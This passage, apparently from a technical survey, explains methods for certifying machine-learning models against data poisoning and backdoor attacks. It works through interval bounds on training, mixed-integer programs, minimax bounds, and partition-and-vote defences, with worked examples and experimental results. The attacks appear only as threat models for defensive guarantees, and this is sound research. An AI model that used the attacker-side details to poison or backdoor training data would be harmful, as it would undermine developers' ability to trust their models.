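An attacker who changes features also changes Q, so the products βQ multiply two continuous unknowns, and linear constraints cannot express such products exactly. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) computes a lower and an upper limit for each entry of Q and lets the solver choose any value in between. The resulting certificate is sound but not exact, and it covers one prediction at a time.

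The limits come from the features. If the attacker may shift each of the d features of two examples by up to ε, their inner product changes by at most

ε × (sum of |features| of the first + sum of |features| of the second) + ε²d

The method uses the formula for Q to turn these limits into limits on each entry of Q. For linear activations, Gosch and colleagues prove that the limits on individual entries are as tight as possible in the worst case.

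Even exact bounds on each kernel entry ignore how the entries depend on each other, much as a box around the parameters does. Suppose the kernel is xx′, the attacker can move an example at 1 to anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and two clean examples lie at 2 and 3. The kernel between the poisoned example and the first clean one ranges from 1.8 to 2.2, and with the second from 2.7 to 3.3. The solver may combine 2.2 with 2.7, although the first value requires the poisoned example to be at 1.1 and the second requires it to be at 0.9.

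The threat model makes the bound more pessimistic, because the certificate allows the attacker to alter every node that the developer lists as unverified. If the attacker controls only a few of them, the bound may be much too high. Extending the certificate to backdoor attacks takes little extra work. In these attacks, the attacker may also alter the test node, so the entries of Q that involve this node get wider limits.

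Gosch and colleagues tested the method on two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS, each with 20 labelled nodes, and on synthetic graphs of 200 nodes with 80 labels. It certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled node. Graph networks again did better than a plain network, usually even when the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, which a plain network does not use in training. On Cora-ML, nearly all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the plain network for changes of up to 0.1 per feature.

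When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with a strong attack, the gap between the two was small for small changes and grew for larger ones. This gap makes it harder to rank architectures by their certificates. The GCN without ReLUs did well here too, but Gosch and colleagues suspect that its certificate may simply be tighter than the others. Looser certificates can't explain its good results against label flips, since those certificates are exact, but those results concern a different attack.

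### What "exact" refers to

Sabanayagam and colleagues present their work as the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. Sosnin and colleagues reply that it is exact only in the infinite-width limit, which Sabanayagam and colleagues also acknowledge, and claim their own method is the first sound and complete one for models trained by gradient descent. The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ on which model a certificate must cover to be called exact.

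The kernel method is exact for a support vector machine trained to its optimum, so a developer who deploys that machine gets the full guarantee without any assumption about width. For neural networks, the guarantee is for an infinitely wide network and doesn't depend on a random seed, because Q is an average over initialisations. The mixed-integer encoding of a training run is exact for a network of ordinary size trained for a fixed number of steps, with one seed and one data order. It also covers altered features and substituted examples, which the kernel method cannot handle exactly.

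On the evidence so far, the practical difference is smaller than the dispute implies. Sosnin and colleagues tested only models with a single linear layer. For such a model, the kernel method with an ordinary linear kernel also involves no approximation from width, and Sabanayagam and colleagues tested that case too. The methods then differ in whether training runs to the optimum or stops after a set number of steps. Neither group has demonstrated an exact certificate for a finite network with a hidden layer.

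Sosnin and colleagues also claim, more broadly, the first sound and complete algorithm for training-time attacks. This claim is too broad, because Li and colleagues had one for nearest neighbours in 2023, and Meyer and colleagues had one for linear regression with altered labels. The narrower claim about gradient-trained models is easier to defend.

The kernel certificate may be unsound for a finite network, because the network's output can differ from that of the support vector machine by an unknown amount. If the worst attack leaves the support vector machine's output barely positive, the same attack could make the network's output negative. Both groups write that the certificate may become "incomplete" for a finite network, but that understates the problem, since everything a merely incomplete method certifies is still true.

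With high probability, the difference is at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. That ratio is 0.46 at a width of 100, 0.09 at 10,000 and 0.01 at a million. But a guarantee also requires the constant, and Sabanayagam and colleagues explain that the existing proofs do not provide it. Their more detailed bound also gets looser as C shrinks, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues' fast method relies on a small C.

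Experiments do not fill this gap, because Sabanayagam and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues report all their results for the infinite-width limit and so do not show at what width the certificates become reliable for trained networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do certify networks of finite width, but they use Sosnin and colleagues' method of bounding the parameters at each training step instead of the kernel.

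## Upper bounds that enclose every reachable parameter value

When the exact worst case for a network with hidden layers cannot be computed, a developer can still compute an upper bound on it by enclosing every parameter value that training could reach under a permitted attack. The calculation starts from the initial parameters and updates the enclosing region at each training step. After the last step, the developer looks for the most damaging model in the region. The region usually includes models that no permitted attack can produce, so the bound may be well above J*.

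### From training sets to parameters

A parameter value is reachable if training produces it from some permitted training set. Let Θ be any region that contains every reachable value. Then

max J(M(D′)) over D′ in T(D) ≤ max J(θ) over θ in Θ

The left side is J*. The training set that causes the most damage leads to parameters in Θ, so the maximum over Θ must be at least as high as J*. The two sides are equal if Θ contains only reachable values. An unreachable point in Θ may push the right side above J*.

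Sosnin and colleagues based their 2024 method on this inequality because the right side is much easier to bound. The right side concerns a trained model with uncertain weights, and work on Bayesian neural networks, which treat weights as random, had already produced tools for such models. The developer also needs to compute Θ only once and can then use it for any attack objective and any number of test inputs.

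To certify a classification, the developer bounds each class's score over all parameter values in Θ. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in 2025, uses a box for Θ, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The initial parameters are fixed, so the box starts as a single point. Each training step then performs the usual calculations with intervals instead of single numbers.

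Consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v × max(0, wx), and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Suppose that after a few training steps, w lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between 0.4 and 0.6. One training example has x = 1 and y = 1.

- **Forward pass.** The hidden unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the output lies between 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66.
- **Slope of the loss.** The slope is the output minus the label, so it lies between −0.64 and −0.34.
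- **Gradients.** The gradient for v is the slope times the hidden unit, between −0.704 and −0.306. The gradient for w is the slope times v times x, between −0.384 and −0.136.

If the hidden unit's input could be positive or negative, its ReLU might be on or off, so the bounds on the gradient for w would also have to include zero.

The method then repeats this calculation for an attacker who can shift x by up to 0.1. The gradient for v now lies between −0.818 and −0.222, so the attack raises the upper limit by 0.084 and lowers the lower limit by 0.114.

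The next task is to combine the examples in a batch of size b, of which the attacker may alter n. For bounded changes, the upper limit on the average gradient is

(1/b) × (sum of the unaltered upper limits + sum of the n largest increases)

The lower limit uses the n largest decreases in the same way. The method does this for each parameter separately, then subtracts the learning rate times the resulting interval from the parameter's current interval.

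When the attacker deletes n examples, the average gradient is highest if those examples have the lowest gradients. The upper limit on the average is therefore the mean of the b − n highest per-example upper limits. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues suggest using this for privacy requests. If a prediction stays the same after any n deletions, a company could keep serving it while up to n people ask for their data to be removed, without taking the model offline to retrain.

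Substitution needs a change to training itself. An arbitrary point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite limits would hold. The developer therefore clips every example's gradient, which means cutting each entry to the range from −κ to κ. The n planted points can then add at most nκ to the sum, and the upper limit becomes

(1/b) × (sum of the b − n highest upper limits + nκ)

The guarantee covers only a model trained with the same clipping. For bounded changes and removals, the developer can analyse ordinary training without modifying it.

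An interval operation takes at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary one, and Sosnin and colleagues found that the whole analysis usually less than doubled the running time.

Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, a method from research on altered test inputs, for the forward pass. CROWN bounds a network's output with linear functions of its input, so it retains some of the connections that intervals lose. With uncertain weights, CROWN gave narrower boxes for deeper networks, but intervals sometimes gave narrower ones for shallow, wide networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter limit each time. They use plain intervals for the gradients, where linear bounds tend to be loose.

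### Why the box is too large

Part of the excess arises because each parameter appears both as a starting value and inside its own gradient. This repetition made intervals fail on the earlier three-step example. The box adds more excess because it ignores links between parameters, as in the earlier two-parameter example.

The calculation also lets the attacker choose different examples for different parameters. Take a linear model with three parameters, starting at zero, and three training examples with features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all labelled 1. One gradient step on the whole set, with learning rate 1 and the loss ½(f(x) − y)², sets every parameter to 1/3. Flipping one label to −1 changes one of the parameters to −1/3. The prediction for the test input (1, 1, 1) is the sum of the parameters, so it is 1 on clean data and 1/3 after any single flip. Lowering each parameter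 requires flipping a different label, but the box allows all three to be −1/3 at once. The lowest prediction in the box is −1, which would take three flips.

The bound is also loose because Abstract Gradient Training allows n alterations in every batch. It does this because tracking how many the attacker has already used would link the batches. The bound is still sound for n alterations in total, since all of them might fall in one batch, but it also covers attackers with a much larger total budget.

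For example, let f(x) = θx with the same loss. Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate 0.5 and uses two successive batches, each with three examples at x = 1 labelled 1. Each step moves θ halfway towards m, the average label in its batch. The attacker may flip one label to −1, which lowers m from 1 to 1/3 in one of the batches.

| Flipped label | θ after the first batch | θ after the second batch |
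|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| In the first batch | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| In the second batch | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| One in each batch | 0.167 | 0.250 |

The exact minimum for one flip is 0.417. Allowing a flip in each batch lowers it to 0.250, which is the exact minimum for an attacker with twice the budget. Interval arithmetic also treats θ and its gradient as if they varied independently, so Abstract Gradient Training gives a minimum of only 0.083.

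If the attacker cannot control the order of the data, the developer can reduce this waste by accepting a small chance of error. Sosnin and colleagues point out that, without that control, the altered examples would spread across batches at random. Suppose an attacker alters 100 examples and training makes one pass over 100 equal, randomly filled batches. The chance that any batch contains more than six altered examples is below 1%, so a bound computed for six alterations per batch would hold with more than 99% probability. A guarantee that holds with certainty has to allow for 100 in each batch.

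### Why intervals never become narrower

FullCert, which Lorenz and colleagues developed separately, also carries intervals through training. In its threat model, the attacker may shift every training example slightly and may also alter the test input. Lorenz and colleagues used FullCert to study how the intervals change as training continues.

Each training step adds the learning rate α times the gradient's half-width to a parameter's half-width, so the parameter's interval never narrows, even when every real training run is converging to the same point.

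Lorenz and colleagues connect this to a standard proof that gradient descent converges. The proof follows the squared distance between θ and the optimum θ*. One step changes this distance by

−2α(θ − θ*) × gradient + α² × gradient²

With a small learning rate, the first term dominates. In a simple convex problem, the gradient is positive above the optimum and negative below it, so (θ − θ*) × gradient is positive and the distance shrinks.

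With intervals, the argument fails once the box contains the optimum. Suppose the optimum is 1, the gradient is θ − 1, and θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference between θ and the optimum is also θ − 1, so both it and the gradient lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Their true product is (θ − 1)², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic allows it to be −0.25 by combining a value of θ above the optimum with the gradient at a value below it. The calculation can then no longer show that training approaches the optimum, and the box may keep expanding.

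Lorenz and colleagues recommend small learning rates for this reason, but these help only if the number of steps does not rise to compensate. In the problem just described, one step with learning rate 0.5 multiplies the half-width by 1.5, while two steps at 0.25 multiply it by 1.56. Total movement matters more than step size, so it is better to start close to the optimum.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They first trained models to various accuracies on 100 trusted examples, then continued with FullCert on data the attacker could alter. When training started from scratch, they certified 75% of test points on a simple two-dimensional dataset with shifts of up to 0.001, and 60% when separating handwritten ones from sevens with shifts of up to 0.0001. Models that started out more accurate ended with higher certified accuracy, but the extra training improved little on the starting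 accuracy of the best ones.

### Solving each update exactly

MIBP-Cert, by Lorenz and colleagues, keeps the box but computes each update exactly. It writes one training step as a mixed-integer program, in which the old parameters may lie anywhere in the current box and the attacker may make any permitted change. A solver then finds the lowest and highest possible new value of each parameter, and these limits form the next box. Each step takes two programs per parameter, or 204 for the standard 102-parameter network in their experiments on two-dimensional data.

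The program includes the subtraction of the gradient, so the old parameter has the same value in both places it appears, which can make the intervals narrower. In the two-batch example, solving each update exactly with one flip allowed per batch raises the minimum from 0.083 to 0.250.

The connections inside the network matter too. In the small network described earlier, with two inputs between 0 and 2, intervals bound the output between −4 and 2, while the solver bounds it between −4 and 0. The difference affects training because the example's label is 1, so its hinge loss has slope −1 when the output is below 1 and slope 0 when it is above 1. The slope could be either under the interval bounds, but must be −1 under the solver's. If the output layer had a constant term, the exact program would show that the training step raises it by exactly the learning rate, whereas intervals would not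 establish whether it changes at all.

Writing the attack as constraints also allows threat models that a box around each example cannot express. Lorenz and colleagues applied MIBP-Cert to a US health survey of 714 people over 50, using a model that predicts how often each person sees a doctor. Some respondents had skipped the mental health questions. When the attacker could fill those gaps with any valid answers, 98.6% of test predictions were certain to stay the same. When the attacker could fill every gap in the survey, the figure fell to 95.8%. Another test allowed for the possibility that anyone who reported mental health above the lowest level was really one level worse, and the figure was 91.5%.

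The test set has about 71 people, so these figures leave one, three and six predictions without a certificate. Lorenz and colleagues write that over-reporting can alter the prediction in the remaining 8.5% of cases, but the method does not establish this, because the boxes may contain parameters that no version of the survey produces. The certificates guarantee that predictions are stable, not that they are correct, and the model was right for only 56.3% of people.

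### Whether exact updates keep the box from growing

Lorenz and colleagues argue that MIBP-Cert avoids FullCert's divergence because it combines each value of θ only with gradients that can occur at that value. If the loss is convex, each possible θ moves towards the optimum, so they conclude that training remains stable.

The convexity assumption excludes the networks in their experiments, which have hidden ReLU units. Their argument also treats all gradients as pointing towards every possible optimum. But each poisoned training set has its own optimum, and a gradient computed on one set can point away from the optimum of another. In the two-batch example, training on a batch with a flipped label moves θ from 0.5 towards 1/3, away from the clean optimum at 1. So even in the best case, the box can only settle to a width that covers all these optima.

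A more serious problem arises when a model has several parameters. Although every point in the box may move towards the optimum, the method then draws a new box around the results, and the corners of that box can be farther away than any point was before. Consider the convex loss

J = 0.2(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃²) + 0.3(θ₁θ₂ + θ₁θ₃ + θ₂θ₃)

Linear regression on three positively correlated features gives a loss of this form. The optimum is at zero. With learning rate 1, a gradient step gives

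θ₁(new) = 0.6θ₁ − 0.3θ₂ − 0.3θ₃

and the same pattern for θ₂ and θ₃. From any starting point, each step brings the parameters at least 10% closer to the optimum.

Suppose an earlier attack has left each parameter somewhere between −1 and 1, and the rest of the data is clean. The highest value θ₁ can reach in the next step is 1.2, starting from θ = (1, −1, −1). By symmetry, the next box runs from −1.2 to 1.2 for every parameter. That step moves θ closer to zero, to (1.2, −0.6, −0.6), but the new box also contains (1.2, 1.2, 1.2), which no step can reach. The box grows by 20% at every step and is more than six times as wide after ten, although every real training run converges. Lowering the learning rate only slows the growth, to 2% per step at a rate of 0.1.

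Plain intervals do far worse here, doubling the width at each step, so that it is 1,024 times as wide after ten. MIBP-Cert greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it. For a quadratic loss like this one, a box is guaranteed to shrink under small steps only if each parameter's own curvature exceeds the combined strength of its interactions with the others. Correlated features often violate that condition.

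Lorenz and colleagues report seeing no divergence in practice. But their runs on two-dimensional data typically lasted 5 to 10 passes, and each pass was a single update because they used 100 training examples in batches of 100. Slow growth would be hard to notice in so few updates.

### Between intervals and the full program

Sosnin and colleagues describe several methods that fall between the exact program for a whole training run, described earlier, and the intervals of Abstract Gradient Training. These methods make the program easier to solve and keep its bounds sound.

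One option is to keep the fractional binary variables with which the solver starts, instead of splitting them into cases.

Another is to replace each product of two unknowns, such as a weight times an activation, with its McCormick envelope, the four linear inequalities that solvers also use in branch and bound. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b lies between b₁ and b₂, then a − a₁ and b − b₁ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

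ab ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁

The other three pairs of limits give similar inequalities:

ab ≥ a₂b + ab₂ − a₂b₂

ab ≤ a₁b + ab₂ − a₁b₂

ab ≤ a₂b + ab₁ − a₂b₁

The right side of each of the four inequalities is linear in a and b. The variable that stands for ab differs from the true product by at most (a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)/4.

Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and an activation between 0 and 2. Intervals allow the product to be anything from 0 to 2.2, whatever the activation is. The envelope keeps the product within 0.1 of its true value, so if the weight and the activation are both 1, it allows only 0.9 to 1.1. Envelopes work well when the limits are already narrow, but become loose late in training if the limits come from intervals that have grown wide.

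Using both relaxations gives a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. It can still be very large, because every weight needs a new variable for each example in each step.

A third option is to keep the program exact but apply it to a few steps at a time. The solver finds the limits on each parameter at the end of a window of, say, five steps, and the next window starts from the resulting box. The budget and the links between parameters carry over from step to step within a window and are lost only at the boundaries between windows.

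The table shows the effect on the two-batch example and on the same model trained with four such batches. The figures are lower limits on the final θ when the attacker may flip one label in total.

| Method | Two batches | Four batches |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals at every step | 0.083 | −0.729 |
| Exact updates, new box after each | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| Exact windows of two updates | 0.417 | 0.521 |
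| True minimum | 0.417 | 0.604 |

A two-step window covers the whole shorter run, so it gives the exact answer. In the longer run, the attacker gets a second flip at the start of the second window, and the limit is again too low.

Even with longer windows, the final box still contains unreachable combinations of parameter values. Sosnin and colleagues suggest adding limits on chosen combinations of parameters, such as the sum of several. Each combination requires extra programs. In the model with three labels, one limit on θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ would show that the sum cannot fall below 1/3, which is enough to certify the prediction.

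Sosnin and colleagues argue that the solver's first bound is at least as tight as the interval certificate, because the full program takes its big-M constants from intervals. Stopping the solver early would therefore never give a weaker guarantee than intervals alone.

### Interval results on larger problems

Only intervals and CROWN have produced results on networks and datasets of realistic size. Sosnin and colleagues tested Abstract Gradient Training on household electricity use, retinal scans and steering angles.

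In the electricity task, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units predicts a household's power consumption. Sosnin and colleagues trained it in batches of 10,000 examples and tracked bounds on its mean squared error throughout training. The bounds were still informative when n was 10,000, meaning the attacker could alter every example in every batch, because the attacker could shift each example only slightly. The bounds became looser when the attacker could alter more examples or shift them further.

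The type of alteration also affects the bounds. In a separate test on two-dimensional points, five label flips per batch widened the uncertain region about as much as small feature shifts to 200 examples. A flip moves a label across its whole range, while a feature shift moves each feature only by ε. When labels are numeric and may shift by the same amount as features, shifting the features loosens the bound more, because features enter both the forward pass and the gradients.

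Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. It had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and a dense layer of 100 units. They first trained it on trusted scans that excluded the rarest condition, drusen (deposits under the retina). They then added drusen scans that might be poisoned and retrained only the dense part of the network. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen.

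The accuracy of the original model is a natural benchmark. If the certified accuracy after retraining is higher, using the untrusted scans will help even under the worst permitted attack. With label flips alone, the certified accuracy stayed higher until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. With feature shifts alone, it fell below the original accuracy when the attacker could alter roughly 500 scans by more than 0.02 per feature. The guarantee weakened faster when the attacker could make both kinds of change.

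Sosnin and colleagues write that a larger clipping limit κ raised certified accuracy here but lowered ordinary accuracy. According to the formula for substitution, a larger κ should lower certified accuracy, since it gives each planted point more influence. They probably mean stronger clipping, which is a smaller κ.

Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even with no poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could shift each feature of a test scan by 0.009. Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to altered inputs, but a low certified accuracy may also come from loose bounds. They note that a tighter method for the test-time part could give stronger guarantees.

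The steering task used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then retrained its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, where the attacker could shift some of the recorded angles. Retraining on clean data reduced the error on the new video. The guaranteed upper bound on the error rose with the number of altered angles, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of the permitted shift.

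In both image tasks, the convolutional layers stayed fixed and the attacker could not alter the data used to train them. The box therefore has to cover only the dense layers, and retraining starts from a good model, a condition that also gave the best results in FullCert's experiments. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Intervals are also looser for cross-entropy with many classes, and neither image task used more than two. The experiments show that the calculation is practical for a large network, but they do not show that the bounds would remain useful if the developer trained all of its layers from scratch on poisoned data.

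## Upper bounds from duality, voting and added noise

A developer can also bound J* without following training step by step. If training finds the parameters with the lowest loss, this alone limits what the attacker can achieve. Alternatively, the developer can design the learner to limit each example's influence, by having separately trained models vote or by adding random noise.

### The minimax bound

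*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies an attacker who adds n points to N clean examples. The developer deletes every point outside a feasible set F, which might exclude points far from their class average, and trains a classifier with a convex loss on the rest. J is the model's average loss on new data. The bound on J* takes four steps, two of which are approximations.

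| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Replace the loss on new data with the average loss on the clean training data | Approximation, fails if the model overfits |
| Add the loss on the attacker's points | Always valid, because no loss is negative |
| Assume that the filter deletes no clean examples | Approximation, fails if the filter removes important ones |
| Let the attacker choose the points after seeing θ | Always valid, because the attacker gains information |

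Steinhardt and colleagues justify the first step by showing that limiting the size of the parameters keeps the two losses close with high probability. The third step is harder to justify because they suggest thresholds that remove around 30% of the data.

Training picks the θ with the lowest total loss, so after three steps J* is approximately at most

M = max over added points in F of [ min over θ of (total loss on clean and added points) / N ]

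M is the minimax loss. The fourth step swaps the maximum and the minimum, which can only raise the value. Once θ is fixed, the attacker's points no longer affect each other, so the attacker does best by placing all n of them at the single worst position in F. This gives

U(θ) = (clean loss at θ) / N + (n/N) × (highest loss at θ of any point in F)

Every θ gives a valid upper bound on M, so the developer looks for the θ with the lowest U.

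The four-point classifier is now trained to minimize its hinge loss. F contains all points between −2 and 2, with either label, and the attacker can add one point. At θ = 1, the clean points have no loss, and the worst point in F is 2 with the label −1, which has a loss of 3. U is therefore 3/4, and no other θ gives a lower value. Adding that point to the training set makes the lowest total loss 3/4 as well, so the swap doesn't loosen the bound here.

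The bound is still too high. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average clean loss of 0.75 would allow three errors on the four clean points, but no single added point can make this model misclassify any of them. Most of the 0.75 is the loss on the attacker's point, which the second step added to the bound. That step adds little only when the model fits the poisoned points well.

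### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues starts at θ = 0 and runs for n rounds. In each round it finds the point in F with the highest loss under the current θ and computes U(θ). It then moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss on the clean data and that point. The lowest U(θ) from any round is the upper bound on M. The n points it collects form an attack. Training on the clean data plus these points gives a total loss of at most M, so M lies between that loss and the upper bound.

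The gap between these numbers is at most the algorithm's average regret, which measures how much more loss the changing θ incurred than the best fixed θ would have. For a convex loss and a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so an attack with many added points nearly matches the bound. But both numbers concern M, so the developer still has to measure the attacked model's test loss to see how far below M it is.

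In the first experiments, the filter knew the true average of each class, which is an unrealistic advantage. Under these conditions, two image tasks were hard to poison: MNIST-1-7 (the ones and sevens from MNIST) and Dogfish (1,800 training images of dogs and fish). With added points equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised test error above 4%, and the upper bounds were 7% and 10%.

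The IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 12% to 23%, and every added point passed the filter. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to poison the data while staying inside F. The upper bound was also much looser here, partly because it allowed fractional word counts.

A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison, so the attacker can move the averages and, with them, the boundary of F. On MNIST-1-7, adding 30% poisoned points raised test error to 40%, compared with a limit of 7% for the ideal filter. With 5% or less, the task still seemed safe. For this kind of filter, the algorithm searches part of the attacker's options by random sampling, which can miss the worst one, so its "upper bound" is an estimate and not a proof.

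These results are from 2017. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang published stronger attacks that broke filters of this type. The bound for a fixed F covers such attacks too, as long as the two approximations hold. It applies to any points that pass the filter, however the attacker finds them, although Sosnin and colleagues describe it in *Abstract Gradient Training* as a bound on gradient-based attacks.

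The method also needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage and not for guaranteeing a deployed system. It needs a convex loss too, because the formula for M assumes that training always finds the best minimum. In a neural network, the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

### Certificates from a vote

Voting requires no assumption about the loss. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on an example's content, to assign each training example to one of k parts. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every test input. Inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote on each test input.

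Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 30 votes for class A, 14 for class B and 6 for other classes. Each vote that moves from A to B narrows the margin of 16 by 2. After eight such changes the count is 22 to 22, and A still wins if ties favour it. The prediction therefore survives any eight insertions or deletions, or seven if ties favour B. In general, with v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for the runner-up, the certified number is

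⌊(v₁ − v₂)/2⌋ if ties favour the winner, and ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2⌋ otherwise

where the brackets mean rounding down. The second formula is the one for nearest neighbours in a different notation, with models in place of neighbours. Substitution costs the attacker half as many examples, because the new content may belong to a different part and so spoil two votes. In the example with 50 models, the prediction survives four substitutions if ties favour A.

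The proof requires a model to be exactly the same after the attack if its part of the training data is unchanged. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds. Otherwise, any architecture and training method will work, and the attacker's examples can be anything.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only 1/k of the data. The table shows results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

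| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With the training set split into 3,000 parts, each MNIST model learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of test images. Harder tasks need larger parts. A vote of k models can certify at most k/2 insertions, so a large certificate needs many models. On CIFAR-10, however, the loss of accuracy from going from 50 to 250 models outweighed the benefit of the extra votes.

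Label flips are easier to handle because the features can be trusted. Levine and Feizi trained each model on all the images without their labels, plus only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 such models was 89.0% accurate, and half of the test images were certified against 392 flips. On the ones and sevens from MNIST, a specialised version certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips, almost 46% of the labels.

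*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificates extend to backdoors if the trigger alone cannot fool cleanly trained models. The certificates guarantee only that the vote on an image containing the trigger will match the vote that clean models would give on the same image.

The method gives no guarantee against an attacker who slightly alters every training example, because the attacker reaches every part and the proof treats a tiny change the same as a complete replacement. Parameter intervals can still give useful bounds here, as they did for household electricity use.

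### Getting more from the votes

In the original scheme, the attacker can always aim at a part whose model supports the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents a method that makes this harder. The method splits the data into kd small parts, copies each part into d of kd training sets, and trains one model on each set. Each model still sees 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models.

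Suppose four models vote 3 to 1 for "cat" over "dog", and ties favour "dog". One inserted example can make the vote 2 to 2, so "dog" wins. With d = 4 there are 16 models, and the same proportions give a vote of 12 to 4. If every small part feeds three models that vote "cat" and one that votes "dog", an inserted example can switch at most three votes from "cat" to "dog". The vote is then 9 to 7, and "cat" still wins. The gain comes from knowing which models each example can affect and how those models vote.

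Wang and colleagues prove that, for the same vote shares, this certificate is never worse than the original. It raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, but it requires d times as much training.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar gain without training more models. A plain vote ignores how the models that voted for other classes score the top two. Here, the two classes with the most votes go to a second round, where each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

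For example, suppose seven models give "cat" three votes, "dog" two and "fox" two, and ties favour "cat". In a plain vote, one insertion can move a vote from "cat" to "dog", and "dog" wins by 3 to 2. Now suppose both models that voted "fox" score "cat" above "dog", and both that voted "dog" score "cat" above "fox". Without the insertion, "cat" wins the second round by 5 to 2.

The certificate has to cover every way in which the attacker could still win:

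- "Dog" beats "cat" in the second round, which takes two changed votes.
- "Dog" and "fox" both overtake "cat" in the first round, which also takes two.
- "Fox" takes the place of "dog" in the second round and beats "cat" there. The first part needs only one changed vote, but the second needs two.

The prediction therefore survives one insertion, whereas the plain vote survived none. In larger votes, when two classes must both overtake the winner, it is less obvious how the attacker should divide the changed votes between them. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival narrows that rival's gap by two and the other rival's gap by one. Rezaei and colleagues use dynamic programming to find the shortest sequence of vote changes.

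On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the run-off certified more images than finite aggregation with d = 32 when the attacker could make 15 or more insertions, and it required 1/32 of the training. With 250 parts, training the models on one graphics processor took about 3 hours for the run-off and 47 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because models with low confidence about the image can influence the result.

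Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain over finite aggregation, of up to 27.7 points, when they train several models on each part with different seeds and average their scores. Most of that gain comes from the averaging, since the run-off itself added at most 3.7 points. The 27.7-point gain also looks odd, because doubling the seeds from 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, with 50 parts and 20 insertions, raised certified accuracy from 27.5% to 47.6%. On GTSRB, the same doubling never changed it by more than half a point.

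### Random subsets and the worst joint attack

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the samples overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong derived a certificate for the vote over all possible samples. There are too many samples to train a model on each, so a developer trains hundreds of models and estimates the vote. The certificate therefore holds only with high confidence. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of published CIFAR-10 results, the fixed partition certified over 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples, while random sampling certified under 40% with an error rate of 0.1%. The random methods cover a somewhat more general attacker, but their error rate applies to a test set of limited size, and a deployed model keeps receiving new inputs.

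All these vote certificates cover one prediction at a time, so they are as loose for a whole test set as the individual certificates for wide networks. Suppose five models vote on three images. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about image A, models 3, 4 and 5 about image B, and models 1, 2 and 4 about image C. Changing one vote can make the majority wrong on any of the images, so none has a certificate. But no model is right about all three images, so an attacker who controls one model can make the majority wrong on at most two.

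Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, write the joint worst case as an integer program. A binary variable aᵢ is 1 if the attacker reaches model i. For a partition into k parts, the budget for insertions and deletions is

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k ≤ n

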